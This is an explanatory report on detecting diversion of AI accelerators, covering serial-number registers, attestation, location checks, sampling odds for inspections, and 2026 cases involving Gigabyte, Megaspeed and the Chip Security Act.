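A register is more useful if it also records which numbers belong to the same machine. Suppose one server has chassis number 100 and contains accelerators 1 to 8, and a second has chassis number 200 and contains accelerators 11 to 18. The register holds each set of nine numbers as a single entry. An inspector checking server 100 reads the chassis number and then the accelerator numbers.

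| What happened | Case | Accelerators found | What the register reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1–8 | All nine numbers agree |
| Server 100 left, and its label is now on server 200 | 100 | 11–18 | All eight accelerators belong with case 200 |
| Server 100 left, and its label is now on a dummy | 100 | None respond | Eight accelerators are missing |
| Somebody exchanged one accelerator | 100 | 1–7 and 23 | Accelerator 8 is missing and 23 is unexpected |
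| A repairer exchanged one accelerator and reported it | 100 | 1–7 and 23 | All nine agree with the updated entry |
| A repairer replaced the whole baseboard and didn't report it | 100 | 31–38 | None of the eight belongs with case 100 |

The moved label shows why the register should tie each chassis number to its accelerators' numbers. If it listed valid chassis and accelerator numbers separately, the inspector would find 100 on one list and 11 to 18 on the other, and the server would pass. With a combined entry, the inspector can see the mismatch and ask for server 200 next. This works only if the inspector reads the accelerators' numbers electronically or can tell that nobody has moved their stickers as well.

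If an inspector finds accelerator number 23 where the register lists number 8, they should look up number 23. If it is registered to a server in another data centre, that server is now missing an accelerator. If it isn't in the register, somebody may have brought in an undeclared accelerator. Finding number 8 matters more, because it could be in the wrong country.

An unreported baseboard replacement looks the same as a moved label: all eight accelerators differ from the record. Recording the baseboard's serial number as a tenth entry would help, because a baseboard that changed along with its accelerators would be consistent with the repairer's account. It wouldn't prove that account, since diverters also want whole baseboards, and Alan Hao Hsu bought hundreds of them.

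### Repairs and salvaged accelerators

Repairs are common enough that a register nobody updates would contain many mismatches. Suppose owners replace 5% of their accelerators each year (an invented figure). The chance that a server still has all eight of its original accelerators after one year is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. After three years it is 29%. An inspector at a site with 1,000 such servers would find mismatches in about 340 of them after a year, and it would be very hard to pick out one stolen accelerator among the legitimate replacements.

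The real rate could be higher. Industry sources in China told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). At that rate, 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each would need between 1,600 and 4,000 repairs a year. Some of the accelerators behind this estimate had been running around the clock for years, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. Many repairs, such as fixing a fan, also don't change the serial number.

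Reporting an exchange shouldn't be much extra work. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support article, explains how to find the slot of a failed accelerator by looking up its serial number, so a technician may already have the old number. The new entry would need the replacement's serial number, the date and, most importantly, where the old accelerator went. The maker can provide an independent check while the warranty lasts. According to BNN Bloomberg, the warranty is normally three years, and outside China Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU during that time. An owner who reports a warranty exchange that Nvidia has no record of would need to explain the discrepancy.

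After the warranty, a "dead" accelerator may be repaired and used again. About a dozen Chinese companies repaired export-banned accelerators in 2025. One handled up to 500 a month and tested its repairs in a room with space for 256 servers. The repair shops that GamersNexus visited also used salvaged chips to build cards with more memory than the official products had. Its reporters spoke to a buyer in the US who stripped graphics cards and sent only the processors to Chinese companies.

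This trade separates identities that a register might treat as one. The sticker stays on the old board, while the processor, which does the computing, is taken away. An owner who shows an inspector a dead board with the right serial number has accounted only for the board. Evidence that an accelerator has been scrapped should therefore include the processor itself, and it would be better to register an identity inside the processor than a number on the board.

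### How attestation works

The accelerator's private key is such an identity. Attestation relies on a pair of matching keys. The accelerator keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone who has the public key can use it to check a signature but not to produce one. Attestation has five steps.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a unique private key in the accelerator. On the H100 it burns the key into tiny fuses, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*. The maker also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine accelerator.
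2. Later, a verifier sends the accelerator a random number that it hasn't used before.
3. The accelerator measures its firmware and important settings, combines these measurements with the random number and signs the result.
4. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificate back to the maker and confirms that the maker hasn't revoked it. It also checks the random number, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
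5. Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the maker's reference values, to see whether somebody has changed the firmware.

Intel, which sells a service of this kind, says one request can cover up to eight accelerators. The reply gives an overall result, and NVIDIA also provides separate details for each device, so an inspector of server 100 could see which of the eight had failed.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, an accelerator's report can also list its links to the server's switch chips, which carry data between the accelerators. The switches can list their links to the accelerators too, according to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*. Both lists are optional, but where they are available, an inspector could compare them to check that all eight accelerators are working in one machine. This check doesn't use the sticker on the case, so a register would still have to record which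 case the eight belong in.

Moving labels doesn't change the result of a check on an accelerator's private key and certificate. A dummy fails because it has no private key, and a cheaper accelerator can't pass as an H100 because its certificate would be for a different device.

### What a valid answer leaves open

A valid answer shows that a genuine accelerator with a particular key responded, but not where it was. The challenge and the answer can cross a border over an ordinary network connection. The results NVIDIA lists include the accelerator's model and a device identity, but no location.

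Timing the answer is one way to check the accelerator's location as well. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a challenge and gets the answer within 10 milliseconds, the accelerator can't be more than 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow answer is harder to interpret because network congestion could also cause the delay.

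Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and the trusted computers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has developed an optional location feature based on network delays, according to The Decoder. People disagree about whether such checks should be compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Still, his account is plausible because Nvidia already has a location feature.

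An accelerator also has to be switched on and connected before it can respond to a timing check, so these checks reveal little during shipping and storage. This is a serious gap, because the dummies in the Super Micro case were in a warehouse. Once an accelerator has reached China, its holder can simply keep it from responding. The missing response is useful only if a register shows that the accelerator should be responding by now.

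NVIDIA's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks accelerators daily or on demand, but only if the owner installs its software. It offers attestation for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not for Hopper, which includes the H100s and H200s in the smuggling cases. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team concluded that inventory management tools in general aren't secure enough to verify location. That seems right for any tool that runs on the owner's computers and depends on the owner's cooperation.

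### Dependence on the manufacturer

Every step of attestation depends on the company that made the accelerator. It creates the keys, signs the certificates, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. Even Intel's service forwards the accelerator's evidence to Nvidia for checking. The chain of trust can be long. Nvidia explains that for its switch trays, a root authority certifies an intermediate one, which certifies an authority at each manufacturing facility, which certifies the devices. Anyone who stole a facility's signing key might be able to certify fakes until Nvidia noticed.

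An inspector needs the manufacturer's records as much as its keys. The device identity in an attestation result is different from the serial number on the sticker, so the inspector needs a list that matches the two, and the manufacturer is best placed to provide it. The manufacturer may also know roughly where many accelerators are, because its verification service collects the internet address of each request and the accelerator's unique identity. NVIDIA says it collects this data for reasons that include security and troubleshooting, and promises to delete it when it is no longer needed.

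Relying on an American manufacturer is probably acceptable for American export controls, although the company has a commercial interest in its sales. Parties to an international agreement would be less likely to accept it. GamersNexus reports that China's internet regulator has already asked whether American graphics processors contain back doors. The regulator would have little reason to trust the manufacturer's claims about which accelerators are genuine.

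### Fingerprints of the hardware itself

Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to an accelerator might be able to extract its private key. Copying the key would clone the accelerator's identity, and attestation couldn't distinguish the clone from the original. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one possible defence, a tamper-detecting enclosure that inspectors could fit to existing chips, but engineers would still have to build its components.

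Tee and Happel suggest identifying accelerators by physical fingerprints instead. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and the small differences affect how they behave. A verifier can measure these differences once, store the result and compare it with a later measurement. Their method recognised up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. This is promising, but small tests can't rule out a modest error rate. For example, a method that made no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of about 3%.

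*An arbiter PUF secured by remote random reconfigurations of an FPGA* (2016) tests a circuit, built on a programmable chip, that turns tiny differences in signal delay into a string of bits. Two measurements of the same chip rarely match perfectly, so the test accepted up to 12 differing bits. The estimated chance of accepting the wrong chip was 2.4 in 100,000, and the chance of rejecting the right one was 7.2 in a billion. Allowing more differing bits would make wrong acceptances more likely and wrong rejections less likely.

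Both rates come from probability formulas, not counts of actual mistakes. The second rate rests on 10,000 comparisons, far too few to observe an event that happens seven times in a billion. If the estimates are right, a false match is very unlikely when an inspector makes a single comparison to check whether a chip is accelerator 8. But searching a register of a million chips for an unknown one would produce about 24 false matches.

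A package's surface could in principle serve as a fingerprint too, because fine texture differs from one object to the next. This would help with salvaged accelerators, since the package would keep its fingerprint when moved to a new board. But there seem to be no published error rates for accelerator packages, and heat, cleaning and a replaced heat sink could all alter the surface between inspections.

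## What inspections and serial-number checks can catch

An inspector can have a good chance of finding a dummy server without checking every server in a warehouse. If one server in ten is a dummy, checking 29 will usually be enough to find one. But these odds hold only if the inspector chooses the servers at random and can tell a dummy from a real one.

### How many servers to check

Suppose a warehouse holds N servers, D of them dummies, and an inspector picks n servers at random. The chance that the sample contains no dummies is

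C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b objects from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every sample the inspector could draw, and the top counts the samples that contain only real servers.

Super Micro's August 2025 audit covered 2,107 servers. If 211 of them, about 10%, were dummies, an inspector who picked 29 servers at random would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one dummy. The chance that the first server is real is 1,896/2,107. If it is, the chance that the second is also real is 1,895/2,106, and so on. Multiplying 29 of these fractions gives about 0.046, the chance that all 29 servers are real.

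| Dummies among 2,107 servers | Checks for a 95% chance of detection, if the inspector recognises every dummy | The same, if the inspector recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,054 (50%) | 5 | 11 |
| 211 (10%) | 29 | 58 |
| 21 (1%) | About 280 | About 560 |
| 1 | About 2,000 | Impossible |

When the sample is a small part of the warehouse, the chance of finding a dummy depends heavily on the share of dummies and hardly at all on the warehouse's size. With 10% dummies, 29 checks would work almost as well among 100,000 servers. But if the warehouse held only 21 dummies, an inspector who stopped after 29 checks would miss them all about three times out of four. At $312,500 per server, the price from one of the Taiwanese cases, 21 missing servers would be worth about $6.6 million.

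The last column of the table allows for dummies that the inspector sees but doesn't recognise. Let q be the chance that an inspector who checks a dummy recognises it. If the sample is small compared with the stock, the chance of missing every dummy is roughly (1 − qD/N)^n. In a full count it is (1 − q)^D. With 211 dummies and a q of 1%, a full count would still miss them all about 12% of the time. If inspectors only read labels and every dummy has the right label, q is zero, and even a full count of all 2,107 servers would find no dummies.

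These formulas also assume that the inspector's chances of spotting each dummy are independent, which is optimistic because dummies from one workshop probably look alike. If half of inspectors would spot them immediately and the other half never would, q would average 50%, but the chance of failure would stay near 50% however many servers one inspector looked at. A stronger check would be better than a larger sample.

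### Labels, boards, power and attestation

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the outside label | The expected number is on the box or case | What is inside |
| Opening the case | The boards are there and their stickers match the register | Whether the boards work and the stickers are original |
| Switching the server on | The machine works and reports a model and serial numbers | Whether its software reports them honestly |
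| Requesting attestation | Genuine accelerators with particular keys answered | Whether they are the ones in front of the inspector |

The value of q depends on both the trick and the check. Opening the case would expose an empty dummy, but perhaps not one full of dead boards. Switching it on would expose both kinds of dummy. Neither check would reveal that a label had been moved from one working server to another unless the inspector also compared the accelerators' serial numbers with the register.

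Attestation is the check most likely to catch a dummy, provided that the inspector knows where the response comes from. The inspector could make sure of this by connecting directly to the server and unplugging its other network cables, so that an accelerator elsewhere can't respond in the dummy's place.

A server that doesn't respond may be broken. If 2% of genuine servers were broken (an invented figure), a sample of 280 would include five or six broken ones. Inspectors would have to open those, read the numbers on the boards and perhaps come back after a repair.

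The stronger checks take longer per server but can take less time overall. Suppose it takes two minutes to read a label and 30 minutes to unpack a server, start it and request attestation. Reading all 2,107 labels would take about 70 hours and find no well-labelled dummies. Testing 29 servers by attestation would take less than 15 hours and would probably expose the scheme if 10% were dummies. If only 1% were dummies, inspectors would need about 140 hours, which they could spread over several visits. Sampling is most useful in warehouses, because in a working data centre the servers are already on and software could request attestation from all of them.

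### Notice, selection and independence

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors follow the same principle. In the Super Micro case, the alleged relabelling took place the day before the Commerce Department's visit.

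Completely unannounced inspections are hard to arrange abroad, where inspectors may need visas, the host government's consent and access to a private building. Inspectors can still withhold the list of servers they want to see until they are inside. Advance notice also matters less if they use a strong check such as attestation, because a few days is enough time to print fake labels but doesn't help anyone get a dummy through attestation. The owner could still use the time to borrow real servers from another site, so inspectors should sometimes visit two sites on the same day.

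The inspector should also draw the sample from the register and ask the owner to produce those servers. An inspector who picks from the machines on display can't discover that others are missing. Letting the owner choose is worse, as L-3's distributor found with its counterfeit memory chips. Picking the pallets nearest the door doesn't give a random sample either.

Checking more chips doesn't help if the inspector is dishonest, as the allegations about a "friendly" auditor at Super Micro and a false site check in Taiwan suggest. The government could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor and having the exporter pay. Attestation also helps, because the accelerators' answers are signed. If officials supply the random challenges, they can check the answers later without taking the auditor's word for them, though they would still need assurance about where the accelerators were.

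### The Gigabyte trace

In November 2026, journalists and a server maker used serial numbers to link AI hardware in Shanghai to a sale in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported on November 27 that a Shanghai data centre had a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. It had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, checked the numbers against its own records and announced three days after the report that they matched shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

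At least some of the Chinese documents were loan records. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that one described a rack of Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan, and that a separate record listed another Blackwell server at the same site and named Gigabyte. A lender wants to know exactly which machine it can seize, so a borrower has good reason to write down the real serial number, while someone hiding the same machine from export inspectors has reason not to.

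Serial numbers succeeded here, but the match came about a year after the sale, when the hardware was reportedly already in China. It also didn't show how the system had got to Shanghai, and Gigabyte said it didn't know, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Like a gun trace, the comparison ended at the first buyer on record, whom Gigabyte didn't name.

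The serial numbers also came from documents rather than from an inspector reading them off the machine. A dishonest borrower could in principle pledge a server it didn't have. The lender's interest in the hardware makes that less likely, but only a visit or a reliable location check would confirm that the borrower has the server.

Gigabyte requires customers to promise in writing that they won't divert servers, and it says the racks went to Malaysia under an export licence. TechSpot points out that these safeguards rely largely on paperwork. Gigabyte believes it later made smaller shipments to the same customer. Nobody has shown that those went to China, but an inspection in Malaysia soon after the first delivery could have given Gigabyte a reason to stop shipping.

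### What a register finds by comparison

A register would let officials make such comparisons routinely. Suppose a maker has issued accelerator numbers 1 to 1,000, and three owners send in lists. Owner A reports 1 to 400. Owner B reports 401 to 700, and also 250. Owner C reports 701 to 950, and also 1,203. A computer could find three kinds of problem in seconds:

- Numbers 951 to 1,000 are missing, because nobody has reported them.
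- Number 1,203 is impossible, because the maker never issued it.
- Number 250 is a duplicate, because A and B both report it.

A serial number can also be impossible because it conflicts with earlier records in the register. An accelerator shouldn't come back into use after its owner has reported it destroyed, or be in Malaysia in the morning and Norway the same afternoon.

Officials can use these discrepancies to decide where to look, but not to determine what happened. The 50 missing accelerators could be in transit, or their owner could be late with the paperwork. Number 1,203 may be a typing mistake. Makers could prevent many such mistakes by adding a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others. For number 250, an inspector could request attestation at both sites and see which accelerator's key matches the maker's records.

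A register reveals a cloned serial number only if both holders report it. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 could have reported every expected number and the register would have shown no duplicates, because whoever had the real servers in China would have reported nothing. Only an inspection that could tell a dummy from a real server would have revealed the substitution.

If 50 accelerators are moved to an undeclared site, a register of everything the maker has produced can show officials that they are missing, but not where they are. If the last owner falsely reports still having them, officials won't even know they are missing.

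The Gigabyte trace suggests a partial remedy. The Chinese records were in effect a second report of the same numbers, from someone who did not intend to inform an export authority. Warranty claims, repair records, insurance policies and customs files could serve the same purpose. Officials would find more duplicates by comparing the register with these records than by relying on owners' declarations alone.

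### Megaspeed's promised census

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company at the centre of several investigations, hired an American law firm in November 2026 to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its export compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Malaysia is investigating whether hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary imported later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, and the US blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies in late November.

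EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 GPUs since 2023, as part of purchases worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. If 1% of the GPUs were missing, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But 1% would be 1,360 GPUs, worth very roughly $47 million. If only 21 were missing, the auditors would have to look for about 18,000 GPUs to have the same chance of noticing. Checking every GPU is therefore a sensible choice, especially if most of them are running and can be queried by software.

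The law firm's census seems to have no published results yet. The firm works for Megaspeed, so its findings would be much more convincing if it published its method and used attestation instead of labels. It should also start from a list that Megaspeed didn't write. Nvidia and the server makers have sales records, and TechSpot mentions shipping data on imports by Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Without a list like that, the census would show what Megaspeed has now, but not what it should have.

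### Nvidia's monitoring programme

Nvidia also requires computing providers in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service, if they want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. The requirement is meant to give Nvidia another way to see where its accelerators are.

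This is better than a purely voluntary tool because providers presumably don't want to lose their partner status. Nvidia could learn within days that an accelerator had stopped reporting, whereas the Gigabyte match took about a year. But a company that exists only to divert servers doesn't need to be an official partner. A partner could also enrol the accelerators it keeps and leave out the ones it sends elsewhere. Nvidia would notice only if it compared the enrolled accelerators with its sales records, including sales through server makers.

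### Registers with random inspections

Most published plans for controlling AI accelerators include a register, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* would have inspectors check each site against it. Inspectors could select at random, because the register gives them a complete list to draw from.

The draft treaty on superintelligence allows governments to go up to 90 days between updates to their registers. At that interval, an owner could remove an accelerator the day after an update and keep it away for almost three months before the next one was due. Random visits between updates would put the owner at risk of being caught.

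### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act could create a register and inspections for exported accelerators, but it wasn't yet law on December 9, 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill the day before. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of that bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

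The act's tracking provisions have changed since the House Rules Committee (2025) published a version centred on location verification. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed something broader in June, and the final text may differ again. Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre accelerators. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether somebody had illegally diverted them. It could take several forms:

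- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its accelerators
- location checks in which the accelerator exchanges signals with a trusted server
- another method, or a combination, that Commerce finds convincing

The "attestations" in the bill are company statements, closer to Gigabyte's written assurances than to attestations signed by a chip. However, the company would also have to certify that it had kept secure control of the accelerators, including during repair and disposal.

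The June text also permits, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of each accelerator's location and current end user, which would in effect be a register. Commerce could require makers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. Its rules could also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that an accelerator is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.

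Rehman's main complaint is that audits are only one of the options and that "periodic" audits need not be random. This is a fair criticism of the text, but Commerce could fix it in the rules without going back to Congress. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. One year is quick for a new technical requirement on exports, but audits and inventories need no new technology, so the department could start them much sooner.

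### Privacy, security and burden

A register would show where companies keep their computing power and how much they have, which could be useful to competitors, thieves or hostile governments. But it doesn't need to hold anything about customers, models or data, and attestation doesn't require an inspector to see what an accelerator is computing. The June text would also have Commerce work out how its rules can apply in countries with strict data laws. These measures would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it, so officials should record only what they need for the comparison.

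The security objection to software that reports an accelerator's location is that it gives hackers one more thing to attack. Owners outside the US may also suspect that the software could do more than report location. The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, limits on where a chip will work or anything that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. That may reassure American companies more than foreign governments. Audits avoid almost all of these software concerns, but owners have to let inspectors into the building.

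Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Nvidia's private assurances to Bill Foster. These weaken the Semiconductor Industry Association's feasibility objection for the largest supplier, though not necessarily for smaller ones. The June text limits the burden by requiring no physical changes to hardware for location checks, exempting accelerators inside the US, and letting Commerce waive requirements that would do too much harm to American competitiveness.

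Honest owners would still file most of the reports, because smugglers won't register their accelerators. But those reports would make it easier to see which accelerators are missing from the register. If owners account for 950 of 1,000, investigators can concentrate on the other 50.
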